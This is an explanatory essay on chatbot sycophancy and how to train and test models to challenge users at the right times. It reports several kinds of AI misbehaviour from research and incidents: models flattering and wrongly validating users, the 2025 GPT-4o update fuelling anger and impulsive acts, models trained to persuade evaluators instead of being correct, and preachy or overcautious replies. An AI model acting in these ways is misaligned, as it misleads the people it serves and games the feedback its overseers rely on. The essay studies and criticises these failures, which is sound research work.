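A chatbot should answer the woman with OCD the first time she asks about the door handle, but it should probably decline the fifth time she asks in an hour. A developer can write down both rules, but the model still has to learn to tell the two situations apart. Most research so far has had the cruder aim of making models flatter people less.

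### Where the habit of pleasing comes from

Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to the people who compare replies during preference training. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply, and that reward models trained on their choices often score such replies higher. According to Yang and colleagues, many later papers repeated this explanation without checking whether models were already sycophantic before preference training.

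Their own November 2026 check of three small open model families used three tests at each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. An older test by Perez and others measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has just expressed. The third averages four of ELEPHANT's measures of flattering advice.

| Sycophancy score (%) | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
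|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
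| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After fine-tuning alone, every model scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

The 92% figure slightly overstates the case. It comes from Tülu 3's score for siding with opinions, a test on which a neutral model would score 50%. Measured from 50%, fine-tuning accounts for about 83% of the excess agreement. Preference training is still not the main source of sycophancy in these models. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the same test, came in a final stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check.

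Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies agreement with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In the preference data, the preferred replies showed more of this pattern than the rejected ones, so preference training does push models toward sycophancy, as its critics say. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning as during preference training, and in every model family the four datasets with the strongest pattern were fine-tuning datasets. The highest-scoring datasets tended to describe named characters and use cheerful words such as "glad".

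Large commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training. The small models may therefore have learned flattery that the large models had picked up from raters. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out, because the companies don't publish their training recipes.

### The GPT-4o episode

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed how much a change in rewards can affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

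OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and pleasing users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

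This account is compatible with the results from the open models. If one reward had been limiting sycophancy and another increased it, then this stage of training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what it rewards.

A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users complained that ChatGPT had become too cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and had GPT-5 use phrases such as "good question" more often. OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. That may be true, but calling an ordinary question a "good question" is flattery.

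When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimates this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them objected to the newer GPT-5.2 partly because its guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

Other users found GPT-5.2 Instant preachy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that the model could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them that they aren't broken, though they hadn't suggested they were.

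The annoying line offers unrequested comfort, though it may look like the work of a model that had overcorrected for flattery. The newer model's reply drops that line but still concludes that the problem is "Not a personal failure", which it can't know. GPT-5.3 also validated users more often than any other model in Klem and Peters' tests. Making a model less preachy evidently doesn't make it more willing to challenge people.

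### Training for warmth

OpenAI's attempts to restore warmth without flattery assume that a developer can change one without changing the other. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies.

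The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals on questions with checkable answers, such as questions from medical exams or about common misconceptions. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. When users stated a wrong belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points. When users mentioned feeling sad, it was 11.9 points, even without a wrong belief.

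Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check whether fine-tuning in general was to blame. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except the smallest, which lost some general knowledge.

These results are a good reason to test a model's accuracy after changing its personality. They don't show that a kinder model has to be less accurate, because Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth and so trained some validation directly. A model could probably learn a friendly tone with less of it. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm, honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but they haven't tried it.

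### How DPO learns from a pair of replies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses one formula, which gives a loss for each pair of preferred and rejected replies:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here x is the conversation so far, y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply the probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it the probability π₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, which it can do by making preferred replies more likely than they were originally, or rejected ones less likely.

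The number β sets how closely training keeps the model to the original. At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The ratio between them has grown fourfold, and the loss falls to 0.41. If β were 0.05, the ratio would have to grow about a millionfold to reach the same loss. Training with a small β therefore tends to move the model much further from the original.

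The DPO formula doesn't include the reason a reply was rejected. Suppose the rejected reply lectures the drinker but also keeps his drinking in the conversation. When DPO makes that reply less likely, the model may learn to lecture less, to mention drinking less, or both.

### An experiment with reluctant clients

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested whether this happens in motivational interviewing. They found 452 points in counselling transcripts where a client argues against changing, for example by saying that his drinking is normal, and had language models write the counsellor's next reply.

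The researchers scored replies from 0 to 3 on two qualities. Goal persistence is how well a reply keeps the conversation on the change the client came to consider. Relational attunement is how well it reflects what the client means and respects his freedom to choose. A good reply scores at least 2 on both. A reply that pursues the goal without attunement counts as confrontation, and an attuned reply that drops the goal counts as capitulation.

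Three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, failed mostly by pushing too hard. They confronted the client in 24 to 60% of their replies and gave in in only 3 to 8.5%. The researchers had told the models to act as counsellors and had described what the client had come to discuss, which may explain why they were less sycophantic than chatbots often are.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models with DPO. The preferred replies were good ones written by real therapists or a language model. The rejected replies were confrontational in one version of the training, capitulating in another and a mixture in others. A separate language model compared unlabeled replies from each trained model and its original on 142 new cases. In the table, 50% means no change.

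| Version of Qwen3-8B | Wins on goal persistence | Wins on attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction, no training | 45% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on good replies only | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| DPO against both failures equally | 42% | 58% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| DPO against confrontation, weak anchor (β = 0.05 instead of 0.5) | 26% | 73% |

Penalising confrontation reduced goal persistence in all nine training runs, to between 38 and 40% on each of the three models. Attunement improved on two of the models but not on the third, Qwen2.5-7B, which had been the most confrontational.

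In one example of this loss, a client says that he drinks his five or six beers over a whole evening, not all in a row. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about that. After training against confrontation, the model told him "That's a good point" and agreed that how he drinks matters more than the total. He would probably enjoy that conversation and keep drinking the same amount.

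Penalising the models for giving in had little effect, mainly because they rarely gave in. For two of the models, the researchers could assemble only 20 and 47 training pairs, so the method might still work on a model that often gives in.

DPO also changed the models' behaviour only when the rejected replies included the models' own failures. When the rejected replies were all scripted, the models learned to recognise the worse reply but kept writing as before, because they already avoided such obvious mistakes.

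Chen and colleagues argue that the optimisation causes the loss of persistence, since a simple instruction raised attunement more and reduced persistence less. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because fine-tuning on good replies alone, with no penalty for anything, reduced persistence even more than DPO did. Perhaps good counsellors push less than these models do, and the models lost persistence by imitating them. The difference in persistence between the instruction (45%) and DPO (40%) could also be due to chance.

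Some of the lost persistence may not have been worth keeping. Qwen3-8B's average hardly moved from 2.92 on the 0 to 3 scale, so the trained model usually still kept to the subject. In the original transcripts, counsellors persisted slightly more in sessions that experts rated as poor than in good ones. The reply about the beers is still a failure, but other replies may have improved by pushing less.

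People also found persistence hard to judge. Three coders with two years of counselling training scored 96 replies. Their agreement on persistence averaged 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 on attunement. One coder gave pushy replies high marks for persistence, the confusion the persistence scale was meant to prevent. When the coders compared pairs of replies, which is closer to how the experiment measured success, their majority choice matched the automatic judge 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement.

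The experiment covers small models and one style of counselling, in which the client has chosen the goal. It also scores each reply on its own, although a counsellor might sensibly concede a point now and return to it ten minutes later.

### Instructions, examples and separate rewards

The extra one-sentence instruction that worked so well for attunement told the model to reflect the client's position without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. Unlike the preference pairs, it named both goals.

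Instructions are also quick to change. OpenAI used them as a first response to the GPT-4o problem, and again in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But they can do harm just as easily. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, accuracy fell by up to 14 points on questions where the user stated a wrong belief, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than when models were trained to be warm.

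Anthropic changed the training examples instead. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also sycophantic more often when users objected to its advice (18%, compared with 9% when they didn't), and users objected most often in conversations about relationships.

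Anthropic collected the ways people push back, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create fictional conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other kinds of advice.

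For this comparison, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. The test is demanding, but it may exaggerate the improvement. If the selected failures included some from Opus 4.6, a new model would look better than Opus 4.6 even without real progress. Anthropic also acknowledges that many other things changed between the models, so it can't say how much the new examples contributed.

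A lower rate of sycophancy also doesn't show that a model challenges the right people. The grader looked for willingness to push back, hold a position and speak frankly, so a model that criticised everyone might score well. In a more encouraging example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. An older model had changed its answer when the user objected.

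If every rejected reply in a dataset is flattering, a model can reduce its loss by being tougher on everyone, whatever they say. To train this kind of judgement directly, a developer could instead write sets of nearly identical conversations that need different replies. The preferred reply would be a plain answer when the woman first asks about the door handle, a kind refusal the fifth time, and urgent medical advice if she mentioned a needle. To get all three right, a model would have to use the details of the conversation. Chen and colleagues' main comparison didn't test this, because each version of the training penalised the same failure whatever the client had told the counsellor.

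Developers could also reward persistence and attunement separately, so that a reply can't make up for abandoning the goal by being especially sympathetic. Chen and colleagues recommend training against both failures, but when they mixed the two kinds of rejected reply, the results fell between those of their other versions. They cite methods that use a separate reward model for each goal, but leave testing them to others. Someone would still have to decide how much each reward counts, and GPT-4o went wrong when that balance shifted. These methods would also need a reliable measure of persistence, which the three coders couldn't provide.

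### Rewards from later outcomes

All these methods judge a reply soon after the model writes it. Anderson and colleagues want developers to base rewards on what happens to the person later. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages signal romantic interest. Telling him that the other person is probably just busy isn't a bad reply, but several weeks of such replies could keep him from facing the likely answer. Tests that judge each reply separately wouldn't penalise any of them.

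Rewarding the outcome creates a credit-assignment problem. Suppose the user has 40 conversations with the chatbot and says three months later that he wishes he had given up sooner. The developer has one piece of feedback for hundreds of replies and can't tell which of them affected the outcome. His friends may have influenced him more than any of the replies did.

Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first comes from scoring each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or offering support without endorsing a belief. Before using these scores, researchers would have to show that the features predict how people fare.

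A more demanding option is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and to reward each reply for improving the prediction. Suppose the predictor gives the man a 50% chance of being glad of the advice in three months. The estimate falls to 45% after a comforting reply, then rises to 60% after a question about what he would do if the answer were no. The comforting reply loses 5 points and the question gains 15, even if he enjoyed the first and hated the second. The rewards add up to the overall change of 10 points, so prolonging the conversation doesn't in itself increase the total reward.

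The most expensive option is to ask people later how they judge whole conversations, and train the model to produce more conversations like the ones they didn't regret. This avoids having to work out exactly how much each reply contributed, but the developer has to wait for the results and persuade people to report them.

This remains a proposal, and later feedback can mislead too. In the *Science* experiments, flattery made people more convinced they had been right, and people who never discover a mistake won't regret it. A model trained on reported regret could therefore learn to make people content with bad decisions. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which preference training taught models to persuade evaluators that an answer was correct instead of making it correct. Developers could reduce this risk by also measuring outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether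 the drinker got up for his daughter's football match.

A developer who can't wait three months could simulate hindsight. Another model would describe what might follow from each of two replies, and raters would read the descriptions before choosing between the replies. They might be much more likely to favour criticism of the novelist's plot after reading about the book she wrote afterwards. But the raters would be relying on the simulator's guesses. If it predicted that harsh words make people see sense, as many addiction counsellors believed for decades, the raters would reward confrontation.

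## How can anyone check that a system upsets people at the right times?

However a developer trains a model, it may still misjudge whom to challenge. It could cause needless distress by telling the novelist that her plot fails when it doesn't, or miss a needed challenge by answering the woman's fifth question about the door handle. A developer could easily eliminate the first error by training the model to challenge nobody, or the second by training it to challenge everybody, but only by ignoring the other error.

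### Counting both errors

In a hypothetical test, experts read 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and agree that 100 of them called for a challenge. The chatbot challenged the user in 80 of those 100 conversations (80%) and in 90 of the other 900 (10%). But only 80 of its 170 challenges (47%) were warranted.

The share is so low because most conversations don't call for a challenge. If 500 of the 1,000 had called for one, the same chatbot would have made 400 warranted challenges and 50 needless ones, so 89% would have been warranted. A company that tests its chatbot on equal numbers of both kinds of case therefore can't work out how often the chatbot's challenges will be needless in practice unless it also knows how many of its users need one.

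A single score can hide important differences between chatbots. The table compares this chatbot (A) with a more cautious one (B) and one that never challenges anyone (C). Accuracy is the share of conversations that the chatbot handled correctly. F1, a common score, combines the share of needed challenges that the chatbot made with the share of its challenges that were needed.

| | Warranted challenges | Missed challenges | Needless challenges | Accuracy | F1 |
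|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 90 | 89% | 0.59 |
| B | 47 | 53 | 12 | 94% | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |

C is slightly more accurate than A, even though it fails everyone who needs a challenge. F1 reveals this failure but doesn't distinguish A from B, even though they make very different mistakes. A is probably better for comments on essays, where a needless challenge does little harm. B may be better for people who have been suicidal, because the threshold for challenging someone should rise with the harm it might do, as it did with the drinker.

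A good test would record how upset people were, as well as counting the two errors separately. A warranted challenge causes needless distress if it is harsher than necessary, and some people don't mind an unwarranted challenge.

### What current tests measure

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, measured a similar pair of errors and reported them separately. They wrote 230 requests for advice and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 of the requests, a fact blocked the obvious answer, such as a cutoff that made the person ineligible. Raters imagined deleting every purely supportive sentence from the reply and judged whether enough help remained. Comfort had displaced the help in 0 to 37.7% of these replies, depending on the model.

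Another 35 requests came from people who were upset and wanted only support. The models sometimes made the opposite mistake and tried to solve the problem, in up to 41.9% of replies. Some models that almost never comforted people instead of helping them often made this second mistake, which averaging the two error rates would have hidden.

But unwanted advice differs somewhat from a needless challenge. Ariel and Laban also score each reply against the person's stated goal. The woman with OCD says she wants to know whether she is safe, so a fifth reassuring answer would probably pass.

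*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) counts how often models challenge people in therapy, as part of a scheme that sorts what therapists do into ten actions. It defines a challenge as examining a discrepancy, assumption, rigid belief or way of coping that may keep the problem going. Five licensed psychologists labelled every therapist turn in a set of real and simulated sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.71 for asking questions and 0.335 for challenges. Rare actions tend to score lower on this scale, but challenges are also hard to recognise. "Are you sure he meant it?" might be a simple question or a challenge, depending on why the therapist asks.

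The team then had three models write the therapist's next turn at each point in real sessions and lead sessions with simulated clients. Another model labelled the turns.

| Share of turns that include the action | Human therapists | Models, in the same sessions | Models, in simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27% | 64% | 46% |
| Reflecting or validating | 57% | 18% | 45% |
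| Explaining psychology | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Challenging | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The models asked far more questions than the therapists did. This may be partly because the models' instructions limited them to two sentences and one action per turn and told them that a single question was enough.

The models challenged clients about as often as the therapists did, but this rate doesn't measure timing. A model that challenged clients in a random 4% of turns would match the therapists' rate exactly. Comparing the model's choice with the therapist's at each turn would be more informative, though therapists also miss moments when they should challenge a client. Baldo and colleagues say that they describe how the models behave and don't assess how well they do it.

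### Clients who resist

A test may not detect a counsellor's failure to challenge a client if the simulated client gets better whatever the counsellor does. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that many simulated clients drop their resistance after a few turns, which makes superficial sympathy look like good therapy. The team built a simulated client that becomes defensive when the counsellor confirms its negative expectations, and tested 19 counselling systems on it.

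With these clients, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 mostly explained psychology and asked for information instead of addressing the resistance directly. An automatic judge still gave them the highest scores on most measures, and Qin and colleagues conclude that such judges reward avoidance.

Qin and colleagues may be right, but they haven't established it. Four licensed practitioners rated six of the systems and preferred one of the team's own, but they didn't rate any of the general-purpose models, so their ratings can't show that the judge overrated those models. Clients also remained cooperative in more than 70% of turns with the general-purpose models. The team attributes this to avoidance, but a counsellor trained in motivational interviewing might call it skill, since arguing with reluctant clients tends to make them more resistant.

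In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did have counsellors rate general-purpose models. Their simulated client cooperated in 61% of its responses, compared with 88% for an older simulator. Four general-purpose models scored between 1.82 and 2.04 out of 3 for handling resistance, and four specialised counselling models scored between 1.61 and 2.14. These scores give little reason to think that general-purpose models handle resistance worse, although the two studies used different clients and mostly different models.

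### When a test treats a challenge as harm

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot acting as a counsellor harms its clients. It combines seven kinds of harm, including blaming and gaslighting, with four roles, from starting the harm to allowing it. A judge model rates each of the 28 combinations on its own scale from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a failure.

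On the scale for counsellors who start the blaming, level 1 is the best available score. It describes "subtle doubt or challenge toward the client's statement" and rates the harm as mild, although the judge's instructions label the same level "Completely Safe". The scale therefore doesn't treat such a challenge as a failure, but it has no way to score one as a success.

One of the gaslighting scales is stricter. Its Level 2 covers gentle reframing that encourages clients to doubt their own perceptions. In one example, a client says that her coworkers have been leaving her out of meetings on purpose, and the counsellor encourages her to consider other explanations, as many cognitive therapists would.

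Other scales penalise the opposite error, where a counsellor treats a client's distorted belief as true or lets a false medical belief stand. The full set therefore covers both needless and missed challenges, but the judge rates each conversation only for the combination under test. The judge also can't determine whether the coworkers really are excluding the client. Doubting her could hurt her if they are, and agreeing with her could make her more isolated if they aren't, so a careful counsellor would probably ask what happened before doing either.

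The judge's ratings matched two experts' verdicts only moderately (0.33 to 0.39, where 0 is chance). A second AI judge agreed with the first about whether a reply was harmful in 41 to 62% of cases, depending on the model under test, when guessing would give about 50%. Lee and colleagues report that experts agreed least about counsellors who allow gaslighting, blaming or false beliefs, and suggest that even trained clinicians can overlook such harm. The experts may also have disagreed because some of these replies aren't harmful.

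The test found failures in 91 to 99.7% of attempts, but ordinary users would encounter them far less often. The researchers had a model rewrite the client's messages up to five times, stopping once the counsellor failed. This works well for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

### Too soft and too pushy

Some studies in earlier sections found that models flatter people, while others found that they push too hard. One reason is that the researchers chose different cases. In ELEPHANT's 2,000 forum posts, every poster was in the wrong, so a model could err only by being too soft. The motivational interviewing experiment had models act as counsellors to reluctant clients.

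The studies also measure different behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) distinguishes between unwarranted agreement about facts, about moral and social situations, and about users themselves. A model could correct a false date but accept a one-sided story about someone's sister. Lecturing is a separate failure that can occur in the same reply as flattery.

Suppose the drinker asks whether it was wrong to miss his daughter's match after a late night. A chatbot might assure him that anyone would need to rest after a hard week, then add three paragraphs about alcohol and the liver. One study would correctly rate this reply as too soft, because it excuses the conduct he asked about, and another would correctly rate it as too pushy, because it lectures him on risks he already knew.

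A test of whether a model stands firm can also reward stubbornness. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tests 60 models in conversations where a user pushes harder over four turns, for instance to get approval for a bad plan. A model fails if it endorses the plan or takes back its warning. But a model that never changed its position would get a perfect score, so the test needs companion cases in which the user gives a good reason to reconsider. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out that a model should revise its answer in response to new evidence. The same paper found that telling models not to be sycophantic can make them more sycophantic, so a developer should measure both giving in and stubbornness again, even after a change that looks harmless.

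Finally, a reply can contain a challenge that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models mix corrections with affirmation and hedging when a user states something false. An expert who reads the reply closely may count a challenge where the user saw agreement. The simplest check is to ask users afterwards to describe the reply's assessment of their plan.

### Building a better test

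Experts have to decide which conversations call for a challenge before anyone can count the errors, and they may not agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement scores were between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, such as safety or keeping the person engaged, so an average of their ratings could represent a view that none of them held.

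Clearer instructions can help experts agree. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, trained five licensed counsellors with a detailed manual, and the counsellors' agreement reached 0.74 to 0.77. But agreement doesn't show that the scales are right. One of the four gives the lowest score to any "oppositional or challenging stance", whether or not the client needed a challenge.

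It would be better to have perhaps five experts label each case before they see any model's reply. If at least four agree, the case can count towards the error rates. Researchers should report the other cases separately instead of settling them by majority vote. In many of these disputed cases, the best reply may be to mention a concern and ask whether the person wants to hear it.

Nearly identical conversations that need different replies would be as useful for testing as for training. Many of the test cases should therefore come in pairs that differ only in whether a challenge is needed, such as the same chapter with and without a plot hole. A model should pass a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that challenges everyone or no one would fail every pair. Chatbot A would pass about 72% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9) if its errors on the two versions were independent.

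The pairs have to vary in other ways, or a model could learn that long messages always need a challenge. The pairs contain equal numbers of both kinds of case, so researchers would still have to estimate how common each kind is in real use.

Some tests should be long, because short ones can miss failures. When Lee and colleagues limited their test to a single turn, the failure rate for Gemini 2.5 fell from 98% to 16%. Dependence on reassurance can take weeks to develop, so some tests should run over several simulated days, with the model's memory on if users would have it. Some simulated people should resist for good reasons, because a model shouldn't learn to treat every objection as denial.

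### Trials with real people

Passing these tests would show that experts approve of a model's replies, but not that its challenges help anyone. Jafari and colleagues point out that in mental health, the consequences of a reply can unfold over months, and raters don't see them. A trial is the best way to find out whether the challenges help.

Researchers could recruit adults who have agreed to let a chatbot challenge them about a goal of their own, such as drinking less. The chatbot would flag moments that seem to call for a challenge in both groups, but make the challenge in only one, chosen at random, and give its ordinary reply in the other. Both versions would have to be honest and give urgent safety warnings. The researchers could compare people from their first flagged moment onwards, when the only systematic difference between the groups is what the chatbot does next. Experts would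 also have to read some unflagged conversations, since this comparison can't reveal challenges the chatbot failed to consider.

Participants would rate their distress immediately after each conversation and again the next day. Several weeks later, and again after six months, the researchers would measure the problem the help was meant to address, such as how much the person drinks. If the challenged group felt worse after the conversations but drank less at the later checks, the distress may well have been worthwhile; if they drank just as much, it was probably needless. Participants' ratings of the chatbot would help predict whether people will keep using it, but they shouldn't be used to judge whether it works.

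The researchers should define deterioration before the trial starts, because the rate can depend heavily on the definition, as it did for depressed young people. The trial also has to be large. It would need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 5% to 8% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Most trials in this field are much smaller, so their finding no difference in harm offers limited reassurance.

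Researchers should keep people who quit in the analysis and ask them why they left. Otherwise a harsh chatbot could seem to help because the people it hurt most had gone. A questionnaire about negative effects can pick up problems that a symptom score would miss, such as shame or a quarrel with a spouse. People can be wrong about what caused a problem, so researchers should compare the total number of problems in each group, not just those that people blame on the chatbot.

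The trial needs stopping rules written in advance. The chatbot might stop challenging a person and alert a clinician if the person reports suicidal thoughts or if high distress hasn't eased by the next day. Independent monitors should compare serious events in the two groups and pause recruitment if the difference passes a set limit. The British trial for personality disorder stopped recruitment for a similar reason. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. That is acceptable when checking for harm, because a pause is usually reversible, but the monitors should require much stronger evidence before ending a trial early because the treatment seems to work.

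### After release

Once the chatbot is in general use, its developer can track how often it challenges people, on which subjects and after which updates. A sudden change would be a reason to investigate, as would an increase in users who leave straight after a challenge, complain about being judged, or keep asking for the same reassurance. If the developer gives an update to a random portion of users first, it can compare them with everyone else and more easily separate the update's effects from those of other events, such as exam season.

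Missed challenges are much harder to find because people rarely complain about them. Experts would have to read a random sample of conversations in which the chatbot didn't challenge the user. At chatbot A's error rates, 100 of these would contain only two or three missed challenges, while 100 conversations with a challenge would contain about 53 needless ones. A developer who reviewed equal numbers of both would see far more needless challenges than missed ones, and might make the model challenge people too rarely. An automatic judge could search more conversations, but someone would have to keep comparing its judgments with those of experts, or it might reward the avoidance the developer was looking for.

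Privacy limits how much of this checking is possible. People tell chatbots about their obsessions and their marriages, and many would object to a stranger reading those conversations, even with the names removed. A developer can count how often a system challenges users without keeping the text, but the count won't show which challenges were warranted. Deleting the links between a person's conversations protects her privacy, but then no one can see that she has asked about the same door handle every night for a month.

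Even with full access, the developer would rarely learn what happened to a man who stopped using the chatbot after a blunt remark about his drinking. A voluntary survey three months later would help, but those who answer may differ from those who don't, and a man who felt humiliated has little reason to reply. The developer could partly address this by recruiting a smaller group in advance, with their consent and an agreed way to reach them, and putting most of the effort into finding those who drop out.
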